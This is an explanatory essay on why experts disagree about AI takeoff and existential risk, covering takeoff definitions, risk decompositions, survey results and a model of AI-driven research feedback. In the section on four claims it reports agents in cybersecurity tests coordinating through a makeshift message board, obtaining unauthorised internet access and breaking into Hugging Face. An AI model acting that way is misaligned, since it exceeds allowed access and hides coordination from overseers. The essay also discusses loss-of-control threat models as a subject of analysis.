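# Why informed observers disagree about AI takeoff risk, and how an outsider should weigh their disagreement

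## What is an AI takeoff, and what does a risk estimate measure?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Nobody has seen one, but the idea goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who speculated in 1966 about machines that design better machines. AI companies, governments and many researchers now give it serious attention. Some well-informed people think a takeoff could plausibly kill everyone, while others with equal credentials think the danger is close to zero.

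A newcomer has good reason to be suspicious of the debate about AI risk. The supposed experts disagree so widely that perhaps none of them knows, and many past groups were sure that disaster was near and turned out to be wrong. Before deciding whether the warnings should make them more worried, a sceptical reader needs to separate the claims involved, because people who argue about "AI risk" are often arguing about different things, and the percentages they quote often refer to different events.

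### Takeoff, fast and slow

An AI takeoff is the transition from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence. AGI is AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. A takeoff is fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes years to decades.

The usual reason to expect a fast takeoff is that AI research is itself cognitive work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop: as AI systems get better and faster at research, they amount to a larger research staff, which produces better AI systems. By their estimate, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such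 companies now employ thousands. But experiments need computing power, training runs take months, and the easy ideas run out, all of which slow the loop. If the loop is strong enough to overcome these limits, the result is an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress take months or less. Chan and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, think this is possible and urge governments to prepare, but they also call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

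Researchers define "fast" and "slow" takeoffs differently. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff "fast" if it took minutes to days, "moderate" if it took months to years, and "slow" if it took decades to centuries. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defined a slow takeoff as one in which economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year, which would still be extremely rapid by historical standards. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and the researchers checked, point out that the two measures can give different results, because a company might go from AGI to superintelligence internally before the outside economy had changed much.

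Another measure, which Tom Davidson uses in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, is the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying restraint in AI development, uses the time from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Its figure for a developer at full speed is 18 months, which comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is on the border between "months" and "years".

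Expecting a "slow" takeoff also doesn't necessarily mean expecting plenty of time. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that "slow" and "fast" confuse how smooth progress is with how soon it comes, and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. The criticism is fair, because if weaker AI systems already help a good deal with research, progress is smoother but AGI also arrives earlier than it otherwise would, as happens in Davidson's model.

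### Four claims in one warning

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend, and a misaligned system pursues something else. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. With those two terms in hand, the warning about AI comes apart into four claims:

- AGI will come, and fairly soon.
- The takeoff that follows will be fast.
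- The resulting AI will be misaligned.
- An existential catastrophe will follow.

Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents working on separate cybersecurity tests contacted one another through a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Chan and colleagues cite the incident to illustrate how developers could lose control. It is evidence that developers cannot yet reliably keep AI systems to their intended aims, but it has very little bearing on whether a takeoff would last three months or thirty years.

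In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her forecasts of AI progress, describes a kind of sceptic who thinks AI will match human scientists within a few years, say in 2028. This sceptic expects research to go only modestly faster afterwards, or thinks the extra help will merely keep progress from stalling. She could also grant that AI systems will often do things nobody asked for. But she might reason that without a fast takeoff, a disobedient AI is about as dangerous as a dishonest employee, and there is time to catch it and replace it. She would then put the chance of an existential catastrophe near zero, even though she expects AGI soon and expects some of it to be misaligned.

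Cotra suspects that many people who aren't particularly worried about extinction now hold some version of this view, and that the main disagreement has shifted from when AGI arrives to what happens next. This is her impression, not a survey result. On the fast view she describes, superhuman AI appears within months of full automation of AI research, then develops technology in months, weeks or days that would have taken humans centuries. On the slow view, the world takes years to become unrecognisable, because machines must first take over the physical work of making chips and other hardware. The sceptic expects neither. Cotra also notes that some of the disagreement arises because people define AGI differently. Those who forecast it within a year or two tend to mean a weaker form of AI, which would have a longer takeoff because it starts from a lower level.

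Other combinations of views are equally consistent. One person may expect a fast takeoff and perfectly obedient AI but still fear a catastrophe, because a government with such AI could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one and escape every check on its power. Another may expect AI to become superhuman very quickly but the world to change slowly, because experiments, supply chains and regulators would still cause delays. Chan and colleagues raise both possibilities.

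Two real opponents show how narrow the point of division can be. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. Among the people they compared were Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who calls the catastrophic risks overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who calls the permanent control of superintelligence an unsolvable problem. Both men treat human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about the present state of the technology. They part over how fast ability will arrive and over whether people could recover from a failure. The question of recovery belongs to the step from misalignment to catastrophe: if people can switch off a misaligned system and repair it, they have had an accident and learned something. (The comparison covers what the two said in interviews, which may not be everything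 they believe.)

### What the number measures

A risk estimate, informally called "p(doom)", is the probability a person gives for a specified AI catastrophe happening by a specified date. It is a credence, meaning a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of past fires, but there is no such record for AI takeoffs. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent is reporting a judgement that the catastrophe is about as likely as drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten.

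Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, shows how a person can build such a number. He breaks the road to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI with the relevant abilities: 65 percent.
- There are strong incentives to build it: 80 percent.
- Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy: 40 percent.
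- Some of the deployed systems seek power in highly damaging ways: 65 percent.
- This grows until humanity has permanently lost its power: 40 percent.
- That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe: 95 percent.

Multiplied together, these come to about 5 percent. Carlsmith calls the figures "subjective, unstable", and they are some years old, but the division into steps matters more than the numbers. The last two steps are easy to confuse, but one is a prediction about who ends up in control and the other is a judgement about how bad that would be. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also separates them.

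The 5 percent is an unconditional estimate. It allows for the chance that nobody can build such AI by 2070, in which case this catastrophe does not happen. A conditional estimate takes something as given. If we assume that such AI becomes feasible, the 65 percent for feasibility drops out of the product, and Carlsmith's same beliefs yield a risk of about 8 percent. If we also take the incentives and the difficulty of alignment as given, they yield about 25 percent.

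The end date also affects the estimate. A catastrophe by 2100 is at least as probable as the same catastrophe by 2070, and Carlsmith says a later date would raise his estimate. The choice of outcome matters too. Some forecasting studies estimate the probability of a global catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. An engineered plague that killed 15 percent of people would qualify, even though humanity might recover. This definition also excludes some existential catastrophes, such as a permanent transfer of control to machines without any deaths.

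Harder to spot is what the forecaster assumes people will do in the meantime. Imagine one who thinks the risk is 20 percent if companies and governments take no serious precautions and 1 percent if they do, and who is 90 percent confident that they will. Her overall estimate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 3%.

A low unconditional estimate of risk is a poor argument for doing nothing, since it may rest on the expectation that people will take precautions. If a minister reads "3 percent" and cancels the precautions, the relevant estimate becomes the 20 percent risk without them. Sarma and colleagues similarly complain that a decision-maker can learn little from a bare probability about whether any particular action would change it. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions instead, about how the future would change under different policies.

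### How evidence should change the number

The sceptical reader has a credence too, even if it is only "very low". How far a warning should move it is a matter for Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 20 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 4, one chance for and four against. The rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

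Say a woman in a windowless office thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it is raining, which is odds of 1 to 4. Eight in ten of her colleagues carry an umbrella when it rains, and one in ten when it is dry. If a colleague walks in with an umbrella, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, so her odds rise to 8 to 4, or about 67 percent. Then a second colleague comes in without one. Two in ten do that when it rains and nine in ten when it is dry, so the ratio is 2/9 and her odds fall to 4 to 9, or about 31 percent.

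The two colleagues' choices point in opposite directions but don't cancel out, and her estimate rises from 20 to 31 percent. If the colleagues had different habits, it might have fallen instead. If the first colleague carries an umbrella every day, his ratio is 1 and seeing him with one should not change her estimate. The multiplication is valid only if the colleagues decided separately. If one copied the other, the second arrival adds no information.

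For AI, the sceptic's doubt then concerns the likelihood ratio of the warnings and the old odds. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely informed people would be to sound this alarm if the danger were real than if it were not. People usually estimate the old odds from a base rate, which is how often something has been true or has happened in a set of comparable cases, called the reference class. Much of the argument is about which reference class to choose. One candidate is past predictions of doom, and another is past meetings between a more capable species and a less capable one, which has a much grimmer base rate.

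Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions, and they are especially practiced at using base rates. Their record is a reason to listen to them about AI as well. It is less clear how strong a reason it is, because Sarma and colleagues caution that skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to an unprecedented event.

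## How far apart are the estimates, and who gives which?

Surveys of AI risk usually report the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked. In the main surveys since 2019, the median probability of an outcome on the scale of human extinction, or the death of a tenth of humanity, ranges from about 2 percent to 25 percent. Some individuals give much higher estimates, up to 99.9 percent, and some of the best-known people on both sides refuse to give a number.

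### The main surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has the longest series of estimates. It surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The questions hardly changed between the first three rounds, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. The median risk estimate was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results.

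This doubling makes the change look larger than it was. The mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 5 and 10, so a small shift near the middle can make the median jump from one to the other. In 2024 AI Impacts asked three versions of the question, and across all three, 51 percent of respondents answered 10 percent or more. If that share had been two points lower, the median of the combined answers would have been below 10 percent.

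The means are so much higher than the medians because a minority gives very high answers. If five people answer 1, 2, 5, 10 and 62 percent, the median is 5 and the mean is 16, which is roughly the pattern in the 2023 survey.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate 2019 survey of 296 machine-learning researchers. They gave probabilities for five possible long-run effects of human-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median probability for "extremely bad" was 2 percent.

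AI experts gave a median 5 percent chance of a global catastrophe directly caused by AI by 2100, and superforecasters gave 2.4 percent, in the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), held between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel, which regularly collects forecasts from both groups and from members of the public. These medians, which don't assume a particular pace of AI progress, come from a Bloomberg article relayed by the Greek site Insider.gr. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* concentrates on forecasts that assume slow or rapid progress. The experts' 5 percent is consistent with those forecasts, as it lies between their 2 percent for slow progress and 10 percent for rapid progress. The institute had already asked experts and superforecasters about a catastrophe of this size in a 2022 forecasting tournament.

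Smaller polls cover narrower groups. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields, surveyed attendees, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts, and Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises their answers.

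For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), MIT researchers asked 272 experts to estimate how severe the harm from various AI risks would be over five years. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the study covered 24 risks, from privacy loss to weapons. The experts answered anonymously in three rounds, and between rounds they saw others' reasoning and could revise their answers.

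| Group | Sample | Date | Outcome asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | 296 conference presenters | 2019 | Long-run effect of human-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | Median 2% |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 1,321 of 2,778 respondents got this version | October 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment; no end date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
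| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 1,580 respondents | December 2024 | Same as in 2023 | Median 10%, mean 18.3%; across three versions, 26% of respondents gave 25% or more |
| AI experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | Tournament entrants | 2022 | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years because of AI, by 2100 | Median 12% |
| Superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | Tournament entrants | 2022 | Same | Median 2.13% |
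| AI experts (LEAP) | Standing panel, Wave 9 | May–June 2026 | Same | Median 5% |
| Superforecasters (LEAP) | Standing panel, Wave 9 | May–June 2026 | Same | Median 2.4% |
| AI safety leaders | 59 summit attendees | February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| AI risk experts (MIT) | 272 panelists | Late 2025 | By 2030, more than 1 million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy | 18 of 24 risks above 10% each |
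| Nordic researchers (Svenska Dagbladet) | 50 researchers and experts | November 2026 | Before 2050, human extinction or a comparable permanent and serious loss of control over the future | Three professors at 60–80%; others called the risk low or declined to estimate |

### Named individuals

In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. Soares calls this "the most likely outcome" in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Yudkowsky does not offer a percentage. Roman Yampolskiy told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a hundred years is 99.9 percent, according to Origo's *A mesterséges intelligencia robotjai hamarosan eltörlik az emberiséget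 a Föld színéről* (2026).

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, is concerned but much less certain. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports his view alongside that of Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report. Bengio calls the present course "playing Russian roulette with humanity" but gives no probability in the article.

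Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, both flatly reject talk of an apocalypse. LeCun also suspects that company heads such as OpenAI's Sam Altman may have ulterior motives for stressing the danger, Origo reports. Neither man gives a figure in that article. Heidy Khlaaf, who once worked on safety at OpenAI and is now the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, objects to the claims on scientific grounds, telling Scripps News that it must be possible to prove or disprove them.

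Published personal estimates probably overrepresent concerned people, because someone who thinks the whole scenario is baseless has little reason to work out whether the chance is 0.1 or 0.01 percent and announce it. Surveys partly correct for this by asking everyone in the sample for a number.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The MIT panel's results concern by far the smallest disaster in the table, though they may look the most alarming. A disaster would qualify if it killed a million people, or if it caused a financial loss of more than 100 billion dollars, even if nobody died. The LEAP threshold is a tenth of the world's population, or about 830 million deaths. A disaster as deadly as the covid-19 pandemic would exceed the MIT threshold several times over but fall far short of LEAP's.

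The MIT results also don't give one number for AI as a whole. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* presents them as a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm, but the experts judged each of the 24 risks separately. If the 18 risks above 10 percent were independent, the chance that at least one of them led to a catastrophe would be more than

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%.

The risks are surely connected, because an AI system that is good at cyberattacks could also damage banks and elections, and the connection would lower the total. But the total cannot be lower than the highest single risk. The experts were somewhat less pessimistic when they assumed that companies and governments would take cost-effective precautions, but they still put five risks above 10 percent and all 24 above 5 percent.

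In LEAP, the same panel's estimates vary greatly with the threshold for harm. Besides the global catastrophe, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62 percent chance, the median superforecaster 70 percent, and the public only 35 percent. For the global catastrophe by 2050, Insider.gr reports medians of 2 percent for experts and 0.88 percent for superforecasters. The superforecasters therefore gave the smaller event a higher probability than the experts did, but gave the global catastrophe less than half the experts' probability.

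AI Impacts also counts loss of control without mass death, while the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of a global catastrophe does not. This difference could explain some of the gap between the AI researchers' median of 10 percent and the LEAP experts' 5 percent, though nobody has measured how much.

The periods that the estimates cover differ just as widely. Hinton's 10 percent is for a single decade, while the main AI Impacts question has no end date. A 10 percent risk that recurred every decade until 2100 would add up to more than 50 percent. There is no particular reason to expect this, because much of the danger could fall within a short takeoff, after which humanity has either lost control or learned how to keep it. Even so, someone who says "10 percent in ten years" is usually much more worried than someone who says "10 percent" without a date.

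News coverage often loses these details. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10 percent "within the next decade". The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) says "this decade" instead, which shortens the period from ten years to about four. The NDTV article reports Hinton's "not an unreasonable estimate" as a statement that there is a 10 percent chance.

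### The effect of wording

Two descriptions of almost the same event can produce very different answers. In the December 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. Respondents gave even odds of the first by 2042 and of the second by 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so a researcher who expects machines to do all tasks by 2042 should expect occupations to be automatable at about the same time. Portfolio reports that the surveyors aren't sure why the gap is so large. Perhaps "occupation" makes people think of nurses and judges, while "task" makes them think of something a computer could do.

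Wording affects the risk estimates as well, though less. In the journal version of the 2023 results, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded. The headline "half of AI researchers see a 10 percent risk" would therefore have been correct for only some wordings.

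Critics say the question invites high answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the 2023 survey, which had led to many headlines about a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Those headlines omitted that the question also covered permanent disempowerment. A more basic worry is that many respondents may never have thought about extinction before someone asked them for a percentage. A person with no settled view who doesn't want to say "impossible" may well pick 5 percent because it is a small round number, and mean little more than "I can't rule it out".

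In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the survey's leader replies that the survey looks less robust than it is because people have misunderstood it, and concedes that a terse write-up of the 2022 round may have contributed to the misunderstanding.

The results offer some evidence for both sides. The 2019 survey described five possible effects, from a great flourishing of humanity to a worst case with extinction as an example, and the median for the worst case was 2 percent. This is lower than any AI Impacts result in the table, as the critics would expect, but the respondents and the year were also different. In the surveyors' favour, a large minority of respondents answered 10 percent or more to every version of the 2023 question. A wish to avoid saying "impossible" cannot explain why a quarter of the respondents in 2024 chose 25 percent or more. The critics have a good case against reading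 much into the difference between 1 and 5 percent, but a weaker one against the finding that many AI researchers take the danger seriously.

Other polls measure how many respondents find a risk plausible, and readers can easily mistake these percentages for probabilities. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers how plausible it was that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4 percent found it very plausible and 33.3 percent somewhat plausible. Someone who puts the chance at 2 percent and someone who puts it at 40 percent could both reasonably tick "somewhat plausible".

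The Forecasting Research Institute once made a similar mistake. It asked LEAP members what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the state of AI most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23 percent, and the institute's report presented this as a probability. The institute corrected the text after a reader objected in the discussion of the forum post *Introducing LEAP*.

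### Who answers

For the December 2024 survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 percent. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. The 90 percent who didn't reply could change the result greatly. If only 20 percent of them would have put the risk at 10 percent or more, the share among all the researchers would be about 23 percent, compared with 51 percent among those who replied. If 60 percent of them would have, the share would be about 59 percent.

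Nobody knows which way the bias runs. Researchers who worry about AI may be more eager to fill in a survey about its future, but Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may attract too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample. We therefore learn relatively little from the survey about the people who build the most advanced systems.

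Other samples are selective by design. Most of the summit attendees worked on these risks, and people who think a danger is negligible rarely choose to work on it. Members of the MIT panel needed relevant experience, such as two years in a suitable role at an AI laboratory, a safety organisation or a government agency. The MIT researchers invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them completed the survey. The rest of the 272 panelists, about 109 people, nominated themselves or came through professional networks.

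Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience a version of the AI Impacts question. The median answer was around 50 percent, compared with the researchers' 5 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap largely to the audience having chosen to come, but it also lists other differences. The Harvard question had an extra phrase about AI development continuing "unimpeded", people picked from ranges instead of writing down a number, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the researchers answered.

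These selection effects also explain why the Forecasting Research Institute's results from 2022 and 2026 don't show that experts have become calmer. The experts' median estimate for a global catastrophe by 2100 was 12 percent in the tournament and 5 percent in LEAP. The outcome was practically the same, but the panels were different. If 60 experts on a panel say 15 percent and 40 say 3 percent, the median is 15 percent. If 40 experts on the next panel say 15 percent and 60 say 3 percent, the median drops to 3 percent, even if nobody has changed their mind. Dropouts have the same effect, and about half of the tournament's experts left before the end, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters.

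The same caution applies in the other direction. The superforecasters' median for a catastrophe by 2030 was 0.01 percent in the tournament and 0.1 percent in LEAP, a tenfold increase even though little more than half the time was left. That would be striking if the same people had made both forecasts, but they hadn't, so the increase doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The 10% figure matches the latest median among human researchers, but it adds almost nothing as evidence. The models learned from text that people wrote, some of it about these very surveys, so their estimates are not independent of human ones.

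### When only 3 percent name existential risk

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only about 3 percent of them concerned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6 percent, followed by other misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Karanam concludes that researchers' concerns are far more immediate than the headlines about extinction suggest.

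This result is compatible with the AI Impacts surveys, because the UCL team asked for each person's greatest worry and AI Impacts asked for a probability. A researcher may put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10 percent and still answer "misinformation", because she sees it every day and the catastrophe may never come. Portfolio makes the same point, and a single AI Impacts survey supports it. In December 2024, 83 percent of respondents thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 percent thought so of powerful AI with badly set goals. Yet about half gave at least a 10 percent chance to extinction or something comparably bad.

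The 3 percent for existential risk also depends partly on how the UCL team sorted the answers. The team counted worries about alignment and control (4 percent) and disempowerment (1 percent) separately. The three categories together come to at most about 8 percent, since some answers may fall under more than one. That is still a small minority, but no single topic had much more.

The two results are compatible, but the combination is a little surprising, because someone who sincerely believed that humanity had a one in ten chance of losing everything might be expected to mention it when asked about their greatest worry. Some researchers may think the danger is far off, or that dealing with it is someone else's job. Others probably give a percentage when a survey requires one and otherwise think little about the risk. If so, the UCL survey is a reason to treat the AI Impacts percentages as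 loosely held, but not evidence that the researchers think the risk is zero.

### Disagreement inside the groups

Estimates often differ more within a group than between one group and the next, even though the table shows safety specialists as the most worried, AI researchers as moderately worried and superforecasters as the least worried. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent. A few extreme answers are to be expected from more than a thousand respondents, so the 2024 distribution is more informative. Almost half of those researchers gave less than 10 percent, and about a quarter gave 25 percent or more.

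That top quarter is at least as worried as the median AI safety leader. By comparison, the medians of the LEAP experts and superforecasters differ by only 2.6 percentage points. The Nordic poll, with a much smaller sample of 50, also shows a wide spread. Its three most pessimistic respondents, who gave estimates of 60 to 80 percent, are all mathematics professors at Chalmers, a technical university in Gothenburg. Other respondents consider the evidence for a catastrophe very weak.

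Experts also disagree this much about questions that don't involve extinction or anyone's view of human nature or government. In 2025, LEAP members estimated the chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts put it at 81 percent or higher and another quarter at 30 percent or lower.

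Many of these experts are also unsure of their own answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to differences between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty. In the AI Impacts survey, 59 percent of those who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones still gave an extremely good outcome a chance of 5 percent or more. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, told reporters that AI experts mostly disagree about whether the risk is 1 percent or 20 percent, and both answers are common in her sample.

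## Which beliefs about takeoff produce a high or a low number?

One person can put the risk at 1 percent and another at 20 percent even if they differ only modestly about whether advances in AI will speed up further AI research, how soon something would slow that research down, and whether people could correct a failure in time. Modest differences on each question multiply into a large difference in the final estimate. The belief about the feedback loop between AI and AI research is the easiest to state exactly, because a short formula captures most of it.

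### The feedback loop

Let S stand for the quality of AI software, meaning how much useful work AI systems can do on a fixed stock of computer chips. Suppose that S grows with all the research effort anyone has ever put in, raised to a power r:

S ∝ (cumulative research effort)^r.

If r is 1, doubling the total effort doubles S. If r is 0.5, doubling S takes four times the total effort, because the easy ideas run out quickly.

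As long as people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI systems do all of it, the research done each month is itself proportional to S, because better software gets more research out of the same chips. To double S again, the total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), but the effort now arrives twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

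times as long as the last. When r is above 1, this number is below 1 and progress accelerates. When r is below 1, every doubling takes longer than the one before and progress slows, even though AI is doing all the work. If the first doubling takes six months, the results are as follows:

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (software about 1,000 times better) |
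|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | About 27 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | About 38 months |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | About 21 months |

For r = 1.2, the doublings take 6 months, then 5.3, then 4.8 and so on, and the infinite series adds up to only about 55 months. Taken literally, this means software would become infinitely good within five years. That is impossible, so the formula can hold only until physical limits bind.

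One such limit is the time it takes to go around the loop once. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth towards infinity requires this "generation time" to shrink rapidly towards zero. In the example with r = 1.2, the seventh doubling begins after a little over two years and has to happen in three months. Chan and colleagues note that training runs for leading models can already take three months or more. If every doubling needed a new training run, the acceleration would stall at about that point, with software about 64 times better than at the start. Developers can avoid part of the delay by improving a model after its main training run, but nobody knows how much this would help. Ord adds that growth can be faster than exponential without heading for infinity, so a takeoff could be very fast even if a literal "explosion" is impossible.

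### Estimates of r, and the dispute over computing power

The most widely used estimates of r come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied the history of three subfields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in this range after full automation, and nothing else slowed it down, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

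In the simple model above, a tenfold speed-up takes about 19 months at r = 1.9 but about 50 months at r = 1.2, so two people could accept the same published range of estimates and still disagree about whether governments would have time to pass a law.

It is also hard to be sure that software progress has been as fast as the estimates assume, because nobody observes it directly. Researchers measure how much AI has improved, subtract the part they attribute to additional computing power, and count the rest as software progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses evidence from Gundlach and co-authors that many software improvements help mainly in very large training runs. In the extreme case, a better algorithm is useless until someone has enough chips to exploit it, so a sudden leap in algorithms would bring one limited gain,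 and further gains would have to wait for more hardware.

Experiments raise a similar problem. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and only 10 percent to the final training of models. If a million AI researchers had to share the experimental hardware that a few thousand people use now, most of them might spend their time waiting. If they could learn as much from far smaller experiments, the shortage would matter much less.

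The available data suggest that a takeoff driven by software alone is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether they do. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at full scale, but researchers already extrapolate from very small models with some success, and large numbers of AI researchers might learn to do it better. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an inexpensive survey asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, with twice the computing power, and with both.

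Tasks that AI can't do also limit how much it speeds up research. Suppose AI does 90 percent of the work a hundred times faster and people do the remaining 10 percent at their usual speed. The work then takes 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 of the original time, so research goes only about nine times faster. That would still be a large speedup, but making the AI another hundred times faster would add little. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" for this reason. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency, after which progress has to come from somewhere else.

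Progress could also accelerate through a slower loop in the wider economy, in which better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, which make better AI. A person who thinks that r is below 1, or that experiments are a bottleneck, can still expect this kind of acceleration, but construction and manufacturing would stretch it over years.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts suspects that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any force above zero as arbitrarily strong, and so assume that any feedback loop must be overwhelming. This would be a mistake, because under the formula a feedback loop with r = 0.7 fizzles out.

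### The main positions

Eliezer Yudkowsky's case for a fast takeoff starts from human evolution. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he argues that our ancestors' brains grew about fourfold while their mental algorithms also improved, and that together these changes let people do astrophysics, though no ancestor needed it to survive. Evolution produced these changes by blind search, whereas an AI could search for improvements deliberately, apply them to itself, and use the gain to search better. Yudkowsky expects such a system to far exceed human ability before any institution can react.

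In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans pulled ahead of other animals mainly because they learn from one another and accumulate knowledge over generations. If he is right, there may be no hidden mental trick for an AI to discover, which weakens Yudkowsky's argument from evolution. The worry remains, though, because copies of an AI system could share what they learn much faster than people can.

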